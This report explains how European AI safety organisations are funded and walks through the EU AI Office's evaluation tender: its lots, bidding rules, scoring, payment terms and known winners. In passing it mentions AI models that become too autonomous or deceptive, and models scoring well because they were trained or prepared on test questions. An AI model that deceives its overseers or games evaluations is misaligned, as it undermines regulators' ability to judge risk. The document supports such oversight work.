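# Government contracts as income for European AI safety organisations

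## How European AI safety organisations are paid, and what a government contract changes

AI safety organisations study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, and what companies and governments can do to prevent it. The European ones are nonprofit research groups, think tanks, and a few companies that test AI models for a fee, and most are small. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with its main office in London, is one of the larger ones. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Center on Long-term Risk, another London group, studies how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflicts. It took in £2.31 million in 2024, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024).

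Philanthropists have paid for most of the work of European AI safety organisations, but some of these organisations now also sell services to governments. The European Commission has issued a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute also pays outside suppliers.

From here on, "European" covers any organisation that is based in Europe or sells to a European government. The definition includes organisations based elsewhere because several winners of European contracts are American nonprofits. FAR.AI, which runs a research hub in Berkeley, California, leads the group of organisations that will advise the Commission on AI and weapons of mass destruction. One of its partners, the American biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had already won a similar contract from the US government (SecureBio, 2026). GovAI has a London office, American tax-exempt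 status and a fellowship programme in Washington.

The European contracts use terms from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. The legal duties of these models' providers began on 2 August 2025, according to Hopkins (2025) in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause, for instance by making it easier to produce a biological weapon. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, researchers might ask a model to help with a staged cyber attack and score how far it gets.

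### Who has paid so far

Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, keeps a running digest called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder it lists, with $409 million for 2025. This American organisation, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy comes next with $60 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gave $30 million. Four smaller funders gave about $32 million in total.

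On those numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the total. This figure covers the whole world, and it is rough because Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and some money is counted twice where funders give through one another. About $85 million of Coefficient Giving's sum also comes from a fund that covers more than AI. Without that fund, its share drops to about two thirds.

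Funding is more concentrated than a list of funders suggests. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in backing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and provided $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. A nonprofit with one grant from the fund and another from a grantmaker Moskovitz backs may therefore depend on his money for both.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropy in the field. It said that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, and argued that a group working on European policy benefits from having recognisably European funders. According to a guess in a late 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under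 the influence of an American organisation.

GovAI's *Conflict of interest*, for example, an undated policy page from before GovAI became independent, attributes most of its funding to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's database lists two grants to GovAI in February 2025, of $2,995,207 and $441,613, and another of $2.8 million in June. These three grants total about $6.2 million, a little over half of what GovAI spent that year, and exclude a further grant made in May. Because a grant may cover more than one year, this is only a rough guide to Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's income.

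The Center on Long-term Risk has a wider range of funders. It names several major sources, including individuals who pledge part of their income, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even so, its income fell by almost a quarter between 2023 and 2024. Its trustees list loss of funding among the charity's main risks and keep at least three months of operating costs, about £452,000, in the bank.

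European philanthropy is growing. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish arms, planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, and in September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Older European foundations also fund the neighbouring field of AI and civil rights. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* reports 17 funding partners and 60 supported organisations. But American money is growing too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient Giving, projects around $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026.

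AI companies also fund some of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs a fund for AI safety. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists recipients including FAR.AI, SecureBio and Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive their users. The forum's members build the kind of models that these groups test. Organisations differ in which funding they accept. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or governments. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) refuses "primary funding" from either, according to CFG's *Our funding*, but lists the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as a supporter of one of its programmes.

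### Gifts, grants and service contracts

A gift is money given for an organisation's general purposes. A grant supports the recipient's own project, and the recipient owes the funder no service in return. Under a service contract, the buyer specifies the work, pays for it and can enforce delivery. Of the three, only a service contract brings in earned revenue, meaning money paid for a service.

Suppose a five-person nonprofit in Utrecht wants to build a 200-question test of how well a language model could coach a beginner through a cyber attack on a hospital. The work runs from January to June and costs €100,000. The nonprofit, the sums and the terms below are invented, but the terms are ordinary.

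| | Gift from a donor | Grant from a foundation | Contract with a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the work | The nonprofit alone | The nonprofit, in a proposal that the foundation approves | The ministry, in a specification: 200 questions, two languages, a report in its own template |
| Who owns the result | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, though the foundation may require it to publish | The ministry, which may keep the questions secret |
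| When the money arrives | €100,000 in January | €60,000 in January, €40,000 after a progress report in April | €30,000 after the ministry approves a work plan in February, €80,000 after it accepts the test in July |
| What happens if the test does not work | The donor may not give again | The nonprofit reports the failure and returns what it has not spent | The ministry can demand repairs, withhold the last payment or end the contract |

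The contract pays €10,000 more than the work costs, and the nonprofit may spend that surplus on anything within its purpose. Fundraisers call this unrestricted funding, and it is hard to get. But by the end of June the nonprofit has spent €100,000 and received €30,000. It has to cover the other €70,000 itself until the ministry pays, and a small charity usually has such reserves only because of past donations.

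Bidding costs money too. If each bid takes €8,000 of staff time and one in three succeeds, each contract won has to cover €24,000 of bidding costs, which turns the €10,000 surplus into a €14,000 loss. Full cost recovery means charging a price that covers overheads, bidding and idle time as well as the direct work. Here, that price would be at least €124,000.

Real agreements do not always fit a single category. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* gives the grant's purpose as general support, and GovAI said that it would spend the money on research and on training newcomers to the field. Although it is formally a grant, it is close to a gift. Apollo Research began with similar funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records $1,535,480 for start-up costs in June 2023, and a later grant of $2,178,700 went to general support. Other grants have stricter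 conditions. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, requires the recipients in one of its programmes to publish everything as open source and caps overheads at 10 per cent.

A philanthropic funder can also stop giving for reasons unrelated to the work. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher because it objected to his public statements. Philanthropic money comes with fewer conditions than contract money, but recipients who want another grant still have to keep the funder's goodwill.

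Governments award grants as well as contracts. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

By contrast, the Commission's contract with FAR.AI's group specifies the risk, the products and the period. FAR.AI's staff set out the terms in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The contract covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from AI. Over three years, the group is to supply threat models, which describe step by step how an attacker might use AI, as well as benchmarks and assessments of leading models. It will also run workshops with officials and brief the Commission regularly on new developments.

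### The public buyers and why they buy

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI for the British government. National ministries and agencies on the continent also buy studies and advice.

A shortage of staff explains much of the demand. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its 2025 report that expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, is normally "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI exists to relieve that scarcity, so he has an interest in saying so, but the AI Office's arrangements also suggest a shortage. The law obliges the Office to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and it has sought outside help to do so. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it on which models to classify as risky and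 how to test them, as the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026) reports. The Office still needs a contractor to build the tests and run them on every important new model for three years.

Some of the knowledge is also very specialised. FAR.AI's group includes SecureBio for biological threats and, as a subcontractor, the firm Nemesys Insights for the wider range of weapons. An office with a few openings could hardly hire all those specialists.

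AISI instead built up its own staff. It has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical employees, and it tests leading models before their release. Outside suppliers add to its existing capacity.

Staff also move between buyers and sellers. GovAI lent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, in 2025, and researchers from GovAI's programmes took jobs at AISI. These moves help officials know whom to ask, but they also mean that some of the people who judge a group's work may once have worked there.

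Safety nonprofits compete with consultancies for this work. Technopolis Group, a research and policy consultancy, won work from the AI Office on the social risks of general-purpose models. It had earlier helped the Office prepare its Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

### The question

Does contract income spread an organisation's risk, or does it add a second master?

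One argument for government contracts is that they make an organisation less dependent on a single funder. A group that relies on one foundation can lose most of its budget when that foundation changes strategy. Government spending depends on laws and budgets, so it is unlikely to fall at the same time for the same reason. A contract from Brussels or London also gives a European policy group local backing, which an American grant cannot provide.

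The case that government contracts make organisations less independent rests on resource dependence, the idea that whoever controls the resources an organisation cannot do without gains influence over it. A ministry chooses the topic, may own the results, and decides whether there will be another contract. A group that hopes for renewal may hesitate to criticise the regulator that pays it, or may drop research that no official has asked for. If the group still needs foundation money to cover reserves and failed bids, it has to satisfy two funders.

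An organisation's size may matter more than either argument. FAR.AI reported more than $30 million of funding commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The AI Office tender, spread over all its winners and several years, is worth roughly a third of that. The contract can hardly replace philanthropy for FAR.AI, and losing it would not be a disaster. A small share of the same tender could pay most of the salaries at a five-person group, and an official's decision not to renew would then hurt the group as much as a foundation's.

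## The EU AI Office's €9 million tender: what it buys and how a bidder wins

The AI Office's public call for tenders is titled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The formal buyer is DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, which houses the AI Office.

The Commission announced the tender in spring 2025. The Future of Life Institute, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, reported a total of €9,080,000 and said interested organisations could sign up for alerts. Bidding opened on 10 July and closed on 25 August, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro. Bidders had 46 days, most of them in the summer holidays, to find partners and write a proposal, though organisations that had seen the spring announcement had several more weeks to prepare.

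Werner (2025) reported for the AI auditing company BABL AI that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology and its uptake in the EU. The European Commission (2026) linked new spending in the programme's 2025 to 2027 work plan to the AI Act and to "tech sovereignty", the aim of relying less on foreign technology. The programme is part of the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027, so any successor to this tender would probably need money from the next budget.

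### The powers behind the tender

The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, bases the purchase on three articles of the Act. Under Article 89, the AI Office can monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the models itself, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

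The contractors mainly help the Office with the first two steps, noticing a problem and measuring it, while the Commission decides what to do about it. A company that faced restrictions on its model would probably dispute the tests that led to them, so the Office needs written thresholds and a repeatable method as well as difficult test questions. The tender covers all three.

### Six lots

The Commission split the tender into six separately awarded lots, and a bidder can compete for one without bidding for the rest. The values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by an adviser at Tendery.ai, a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

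| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1,800,000 |
| 2 | Cyber offence, such as finding security holes or writing hacking tools | €2,000,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control over systems that become too autonomous or deceptive | €1,800,000 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people, for example through persuasive conversation | €1,200,000 |
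| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination or threats to free speech | €1,200,000 |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface: software for testing models that act on their own | €1,080,000 |

The values in the table add up to the €9,080,000 announced in spring, which is some reason to trust them. But licitatia.ro lists an estimated value of €9,330,000 for the tender that opened in July. SamuelK probably took his numbers from the earlier announcement, although he posted them ten days after the tender opened. The listing gives only a total for all six lots, so it doesn't show how the extra €250,000 is divided among them. The table is best read as a close guide to the size of each lot.

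### The tasks in order

Lots 1 to 5 share six tasks, though their scope varies by lot. The work starts with workshops in which the contractor and the AI Office build a risk model. They write scenarios of how harm could happen, then set thresholds for how capable an AI model must be to cause concern.

In the cyber lot, for example, a workshop might consider a gang of unskilled criminals who want to shut down a water company. Participants would list the steps of the attack and mark those the gang could not manage without help. They might then agree that a model crosses the threshold if it completes three of the five hardest steps in at least half of its attempts. This example and its numbers are invented, but every later test result depends on such a choice. A dangerous model will pass if the threshold is too high, and the Office will flag every new release if it is too low. An organisation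 that helps set the threshold can therefore influence enforcement more than one that only writes test questions.

The contractor then builds new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if the questions and answers circulate there, a model may score well because it has seen them before. A provider that knows the questions could also prepare its model for them.

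In the third task, the contractor fits existing public tests into the risk model, so the Office knows which step of which scenario each test measures. Public tests are cheap to run, and other researchers have often published scores that the Office can compare with its own. But a high score on a public test is weaker evidence than one on an unpublished test, because the AI model may have been trained on the questions.

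Next, the contractor writes a reference procedure for assessing risk and a template for reporting the results. With a fixed procedure, the Office can compare a model it tests in March with a rival's model it tests in October, even if different people run the tests.

The Office can also order more complex evaluations, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model despite its safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. For example, 40 volunteers might attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, with half of them allowed to use the model. If 12 of the 20 with the model succeed and 5 of the 20 without it, the uplift is 35 percentage points. Uplift studies are expensive because someone has to recruit, train and supervise the volunteers.

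On-demand work is also hard to price, because the contractor has to keep experts available without knowing how often the Office will call on them. If the price leaves out the time they spend waiting, the contract will not cover the contractor's full costs.

Finally, the contractor regularly briefs the Commission on new models, sources of risk, safeguards, incidents and elicitation techniques (ways of getting a model to show everything it can do). Many safety groups already follow these developments for their own research, so the contract would pay them for work that donors have usually funded.

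The work in Lot 6 is more like a software firm's than a think tank's. The contractor supplies software, cloud computing support and a method for running many kinds of test, especially tests in which a model acts over many steps, for example by using a web browser.

### Who may bid

The bidding terms from here on come from another DG CNECT tender of 2025, the European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*. That tender was for two chatbots that explain the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its terms stand in for those of the AI safety tender, which may differ. The rules on access, partnership and liability are general and probably carry over. Minimum turnover, scoring weights and payment dates depend more on the purchase and could be quite different.

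A reader asked SamuelK whether organisations outside the EU could bid for the AI safety tender. According to the GPT-generated summary he gave in reply, an organisation from a country without access could still take part as a subcontractor. The chatbot terms contain the same exemption.

Under those terms, a bidder may come from any EU country, or from a country that has a procurement agreement with the EU or has ratified the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The United Kingdom and the United States both belong to the WTO agreement, so a nonprofit in London or Berkeley could bid directly. Subcontractors may come from elsewhere if they are not under EU sanctions and the bidder is not using them to get around the access rules.

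A foreign bidder may still lose quality points. In the chatbot tender, the Commission scored how well the technical design supported "digital sovereignty", for example by using European language models. This was part of one criterion worth 10 of the 100 quality points. If the AI safety tender had a similar criterion, an American nonprofit would have had a reason to look for a European partner.

Before bidding, each organisation has to join the Commission's register of participants, and it may have to supply documents on its legal status and finances. It must also prove its country of establishment and declare that no legal grounds for exclusion apply to it. A nonprofit of fifteen people preparing these papers for the first time has to take staff away from research, while a consultancy that bids every month has them ready. The nonprofit can reuse much of the work in later bids.

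### Alone, in a consortium or as a subcontractor

An organisation can bid alone or in a consortium, a group that bids together and enters into the contract jointly. One member leads the consortium and signs for the others.

All members of a consortium are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can hold any one of them responsible for the whole contract. If three nonprofits shared a €1.8 million lot equally and one closed in the second year, the other two would still have to deliver its share of the work. If they failed, the Commission could pursue either of them for the full loss. This term probably puts small organisations at the greatest disadvantage, because a large consultancy can absorb a failed partner more easily than a charity with a few months of reserves.

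The Commission also rejects a bid if the consortium's membership changes between the bidding deadline and the signing of the contract, with narrow exceptions such as a merger or the removal of a member that falls under sanctions. Partners who met in August would therefore be committed to each other for months before they knew whether they had won.

A subcontractor works for the contract holder and has no contract with the Commission. The contract holder remains liable to the Commission, so subcontracting is the safer route for a small group, but the contract holder decides what the subcontractor does and when it gets paid. Under the chatbot terms, a bidder only has to name subcontractors that it expects to do more than 15 per cent of the work, or whose abilities it needs in order to qualify. The bidder needs the Commission's written approval to replace a named subcontractor before the contract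 is signed. An unnamed nonprofit with a 10 per cent share does not have this protection.

An organisation may not join two rival bids as a full member, but it may bid in one group and subcontract to another, provided that the two bidders do not subcontract to each other. In the AI safety tender, FAR.AI leads Lot 1 and does red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Combining roles in this way lets a specialist group work on several lots without carrying the liability for each.

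### Proving the ability to do the work

The Commission also sets minimum levels of financial and professional capacity. In the chatbot tender, it required an average turnover of more than €100,000 a year over the last two financial years. It counted the combined turnover of the bidders and the organisations they relied on, so a tiny group could qualify through a larger partner. A fifteen-person nonprofit would normally pass this test alone. The Center on Long-term Risk, for example, had more than twenty times that income in 2024. The minimum for a €1.8 million lot may well be higher.

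The requirement to show past projects is a bigger obstacle. The chatbot bidders had to show two similar projects from the last three years worth at least €50,000 each, and one analytics project worth at least €35,000. They had to state the amount invoiced for each project, and the Commission could ask for a statement from the client. The team also needed a data protection lawyer with five years of experience.

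A nonprofit that built excellent tests of AI models with grant money might have no client or invoice to cite, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept such a project as a reference. Consultancies have plenty of invoices, but few had done anything like an uplift study before 2025, so a strict demand for similar work could exclude them too. The bidders in the best position have already worked for the same buyer, as Technopolis Group had before it won the sociotechnical work.

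SamuelK thought that organisations with fewer than 15 people needed a partner, and that those with 15 to 50 might manage alone. This is an adviser's rule of thumb, and the chatbot terms set no minimum headcount. He also said that new AI tenders routinely go to the same consultants, who win because they know the paperwork, though most know little about the issues. He offered safety groups free help with their bids, but his company sells such help, and he gave no statistics on who wins. His account still shows that some safety groups came to the process late. He posted it five weeks before the deadline, and his webinar for finding bid partners took place on 18 August, one week before bidding closed.

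### Ties to the companies under test

Under the chatbot terms, the Commission presumes a conflict of interest if anyone working on the contract has worked for, advised or represented a very large online platform or search engine in the previous three years. The bidder then has to propose measures to reduce the conflict. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it can decide that the bidder lacks the professional capacity to do the work.

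An equivalent of the chatbot rule for the AI safety tender would naturally cover the companies that build general-purpose models. This could be awkward for safety nonprofits, because the people who know most about testing these models have often worked at AI companies or tested models for them. FAR.AI and SecureBio have also taken grants from the Frontier Model Forum's fund. The chatbot rule covers jobs, advice and board seats, and does not mention grants. But it also requires bidders to disclose their relationships with the companies, and a cautious bidder would probably include grants.

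Consultancies have the same problem on a larger scale, since many of them sell services to technology companies. But a firm with 500 employees can usually find eight people without such ties. A nonprofit of fifteen may have only two people who can run a red-teaming exercise, and if one of them left an AI company last year, it has no one to replace them. A nonprofit that has always refused money from AI companies, though, can make this declaration easily.

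### Price and quality

The Commission then scores the bids that meet the minimum requirements. In the chatbot tender, price counted for 40 per cent of the score and quality for 60. The cheapest bid got the full 40 points for price, and every other bid got 40 times the cheapest price divided by its own price. Each bid got a quality score out of 100, which the Commission multiplied by 0.6.

Suppose a consultancy and a nonprofit compete for a €1.2 million lot. The consultancy bids €1 million and scores 70 for quality, while the nonprofit bids the full €1.2 million and scores 80.

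- The consultancy gets 40 points for price and 42 for quality, a total of 82.
- The nonprofit gets 33.3 points for price and 48 for quality, a total of 81.3.

The nonprofit loses, although its proposal is clearly better. It would have needed a lead of just over 11 quality points to make up for a price 20 per cent above the cheapest. If price had counted for 30 per cent and quality for 70 per cent, the nonprofit would have won by 81 points to 79.

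If a foundation already pays the nonprofit's rent and management, the nonprofit can leave €100,000 of overheads out of its price, bid €1.1 million, score 84.4 and win. But the foundation has then paid €100,000 towards a service for the Commission, and the contract leaves the nonprofit no surplus to spend on anything else. Donors can help a nonprofit win government work this way, but the nonprofit then depends on them to deliver it. The Commission can also reject an abnormally low bid.

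The quality score depends on more than technical knowledge. In the chatbot tender, 50 of the 100 quality points were for the technical approach, 30 were for the timetable, team and handling of risks, and 20 were for long-term maintenance and how easily the Commission could adapt the product. A bid had to earn at least half of the points in each category, so a group of excellent researchers could fail because of a careless project plan. Consultancies have written many such plans, and this is probably the kind of paperwork SamuelK had in mind. A small nonprofit can learn to write them or find a partner that already can.

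### Who owns the tests

The Commission's standard service contracts normally give the EU ownership of the results. The contractor keeps its rights in material it created before the contract, but gives the EU a licence to use it. The AI safety contracts may depart from these terms, but the Commission has specified that the new evaluation tools are to be private to it. A nonprofit that brings its own bank of test questions would be wise to list them before it signs, so that no one later mistakes them for results of the contract.

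Secrecy hurts a research nonprofit more than a consultancy. Consultants routinely write reports that only their client reads, but researchers build their reputations on published work, and foundations often judge a group by it. After three years of good work on a secret test, a nonprofit may have little to show its next donor. Secrecy also rules out some grants that could otherwise help fund the same test. For example, a group could not use one of the Foresight Institute's open-source grants to build a private tool for the Commission.

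Secret work helps with later bids to governments. Under terms like those of the chatbot tender, a secret project could still count as a reference, since the bidder only has to describe the project's scope and value and may have to provide a statement from the client. A nonprofit that does a lot of secret work may find it easier to win contracts but harder to win grants.

### Payment

In the chatbot tender, the European Commission linked payment to three deliverables, due in months 5, 12 and 18. The Commission has 30 days to approve or reject each one. If it does not reply in time, the deliverable counts as approved. If it rejects the work, the contractor has 15 days to correct it and the Commission has another 30 days to review it. One rejection can therefore extend approval to 75 days.

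For a small organisation, the wait for the first payment may be the hardest part of the contract. A contractor delivering a three-year, €1.8 million lot might spend €50,000 a month. If there was no advance and the first payment depended on a deliverable in month 5, the contractor would have spent €250,000 by then. If approval took the full 75 days, it would spend about €125,000 more, for a total of €375,000. That is close to three quarters of the reserve that the Center on Long-term Risk's trustees want to keep for emergencies. Consortium members can share these costs, and a subcontractor can try to negotiate earlier payment from the contract holder. A consultancy with many clients can cover the costs from its other income.

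The winner, whether a nonprofit or a consultancy, also has an advantage when the Commission wants more of the same work. In the chatbot tender, the Commission reserved the right to buy similar services from the contractor within three years of signing, worth up to half of the original contract, by negotiating directly instead of holding a new open competition. On a €1.8 million lot, that would be up to another €900,000.

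## Who won the AI Office tender, and what each may be paid

Safety nonprofits lead one of the three lots with a known winner, and consultancies lead the other two. FAR.AI's group won Lot 1, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Capgemini, a French consulting and technology company with more than 300,000 employees, leads the lot on cyber offence, and Technopolis Group leads the lot on sociotechnical risks.

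The winners of Lot 3 (loss of control) and Lot 6 (the agentic evaluation interface) could not be found. FAR.AI does red-teaming on Lot 4 (harmful manipulation), but its announcement does not name the organisation in charge. The number of bids and the award values could not be found for any of the six lots. The EU normally publishes both in an award notice, so the notice for tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032 would provide real figures to replace several of the estimates below.

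Going by the values in the tender, nonprofits lead lots worth €1.8 million and consultancies lead lots worth €3.2 million. The leaders of the other three lots, worth €4.08 million, are unknown. Loss of control is a central subject for many safety nonprofits, so they may have won more than this count suggests.

### FAR.AI's group

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* names three partners, including FAR.AI itself, and three subcontractors.

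| Organisation | Home | Position | Specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Berkeley, California | Leader | AI safety research and red-teaming |
| SecureBio | United States | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Paris | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | London | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Not stated | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Not stated | Subcontractor | Evaluation engineering |

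SecureBio's announcement describes all six organisations as members of the consortium, while FAR.AI separates partners from subcontractors. FAR.AI's version probably matches the contract, because FAR.AI signs it as the consortium's leader. Under terms like those of the chatbot tender, the Commission could hold a partner such as SaferAI or SecureBio responsible for work that FAR.AI failed to deliver, but not a subcontractor such as GovAI.

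An invented example shows how the specialisms could fit together. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an amateur who reaches each step has a 50, 40, 20 and 50 per cent chance of completing it. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of completing the whole attack. If a model's advice raises the chance of completing the third step from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 6 per cent.

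GovAI and SaferAI have the skills to list the steps and combine the estimates. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights know the weapons well enough to judge which steps are hard and write questions that test a model on them. Equistamp's role is evaluation engineering, which means building the software that puts those questions to a model and records the answers. FAR.AI's red-teamers can then check whether a user could get the same advice out of the model despite its safeguards. The group has not published its division of labour, so other members may do some of these tasks.

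SecureBio has given the most detail about its share, which has four parts. It will first fit existing tests into the Commission's framework, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. It will also write custom tests for threats the existing tests don't cover.

Its third task is quality control, which includes giving the tests to human experts. The experts' scores help officials judge a model's result. For example, a model that answers 45 per cent of the questions correctly outperforms specialists who average 30 per cent. Finally, SecureBio will build infrastructure so that the Office can run the biological tests in the same way on each new model.

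Because SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test before it won this contract, it would keep its rights in the test under the Commission's standard terms and license it to the EU. Reusing the test costs less than building a new one, so SecureBio may earn more on this part of the work than a newcomer could.

SecureBio had also sold this kind of work before. Its first major government contract for biological tests came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. If the safety tender required past projects for paying clients, as the chatbot tender did, that contract would have been a useful reference for the whole group.

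FAR.AI announced the result on 2 February 2026, a little over five months after bidding closed. Its members had to keep enough staff available during that time to start the work if they won. The three-year contract should run until early 2029.

### The two groups led by consultancies

Technopolis Group gives no lot number for its work on sociotechnical risks, but the subject matches Lot 5. Its collaborators include TNO, the Dutch national institute for applied research, and WIK-Consult, a German consultancy that specialises in regulated industries such as telecoms. It is also working with Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch nonprofit that examines whether algorithms treat people fairly, an organisation called Spark, and academics from Leiden University and the University of Oxford. The work started with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

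The group's tasks are largely the same as those of Lot 1, plus a technical compliance toolkit, but sociotechnical risks are harder to express as steps and thresholds. A person either completes a stage of a laboratory procedure or doesn't, but whether a model discriminates in hiring depends on which groups a tester compares, how large a gap counts as unfair and what the law allows. Technopolis describes the work as technical, legal and policy-relevant, which helps explain why its group includes fewer AI testers and more researchers in law and policy.

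Algorithm Audit's place in the group shows that a small nonprofit can win this kind of work without leading a bid. Technopolis refers to the other members only as collaborators, so Algorithm Audit could be a full partner with joint liability or a subcontractor with none. A small organisation has good reason to ask which role it would have before joining a bid led by a much larger one, because the leader can usually absorb a loss that would force a small partner to close.

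The third known group, led by Capgemini, works on cyber offence, which matches Lot 2, the largest of the six lots at €2 million. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists Capgemini's partners as Wavestone, another French consulting firm, and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory. The article names no safety nonprofit in the group.

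Consultancies had an advantage in this lot. Companies have for decades paid for penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a client's systems, so a firm like Capgemini can show plenty of past projects and move experienced staff onto a new one. Hardly any companies pay to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the people who had built such tests by 2025 worked at research groups or AI companies, and conflict-of-interest rules may have kept out some of the AI companies' staff.

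The way the European Commission advertised the tender may also have helped consultancies. Its notice classified the purchase as "evaluation consultancy services", under procurement code 79419000. Suppliers use these codes to set up alerts for new tenders. A consultancy is likely to follow that code already, while a research group that has never sold to the EU may not know it exists.

ITPro suggests that the cyber work could lead to mandatory audits of powerful models before companies release them in the EU. That goes further than the tender, which covers help with monitoring and evaluating models under the Commission's existing powers. Requiring models to pass an audit before release would probably need new legislation.

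The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a nonprofit quoted by ITPro, thinks the scheme's success depends on whether the audits are rigorous, transparent and resilient to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Transparency will be difficult because the new tests have to stay private for the scores to be meaningful. The Office could still publish its methods and overall results, which would let outside researchers check some of the work without seeing the questions.

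### What each organisation may earn

If the Lot 1 contract is worth the full €1.8 million, it pays €600,000 a year for three years. An even split among the six organisations would give each €100,000 a year. The actual split and the final price are not public.

The same calculation gives very different sums for the other two lots. Leiden and Oxford each count as one member in Lot 5, although Technopolis mentions only academics from the two universities. ITPro gives no end date for the cyber contract, so its length in the table, also three years, is an assumption.

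| Lot | Tender value | Value per year | Organisations named | Even share per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CBRN risks | €1,800,000 | €600,000 | 6 | €100,000 |
| 2, cyber offence | €2,000,000 | €667,000 | 3 | €222,000 |
| 5, sociotechnical risks | €1,200,000 | €400,000 | 7 | €57,000 |

The actual price of Lot 1 could be lower or higher than €1.8 million, but this would change the estimated even share by only 10 or 15 per cent. Price counted towards the score in the chatbot tender, so bidders in the safety tender probably had a reason to bid below the maximum. A bid 10 per cent below it would reduce the even share to €90,000 a year. But the total in the July listing was €250,000 higher than the one announced in spring. If all of that went to Lot 1, which is unlikely, the even share would rise to about €114,000.

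How the group divides the money matters much more. The leader usually takes a larger share because it manages the contract, reports to the Commission and carries much of the risk. As an invented example, if FAR.AI took 40 per cent, SecureBio and SaferAI took 20 per cent each, and the three subcontractors divided the rest equally, FAR.AI would receive €240,000 a year, each partner €120,000 and each subcontractor €40,000. A subcontractor named in the announcement could therefore earn less than half of an even share. FAR.AI also earns an unknown amount from Lot 4.

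An even share of Lot 1 would almost pay for one researcher in Paris on a salary of €70,000. If the employer adds 25 per cent for social contributions and pensions, the cost is €87,500, and another 20 per cent for rent, management and accounting brings it to €105,000. For a researcher in London or Berkeley earning €120,000, the same additions bring the total to €180,000, and the same share would cover a little over half a post.

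GovAI's accounts suggest a higher cost per researcher. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 and has 40 staff, which comes to about $297,500 each, or €254,000 at $1.17 to the euro. An even share of Lot 1 would pay for about 40 per cent of that. But this figure overstates what one researcher costs, because GovAI's spending also includes fellowships and other programmes.

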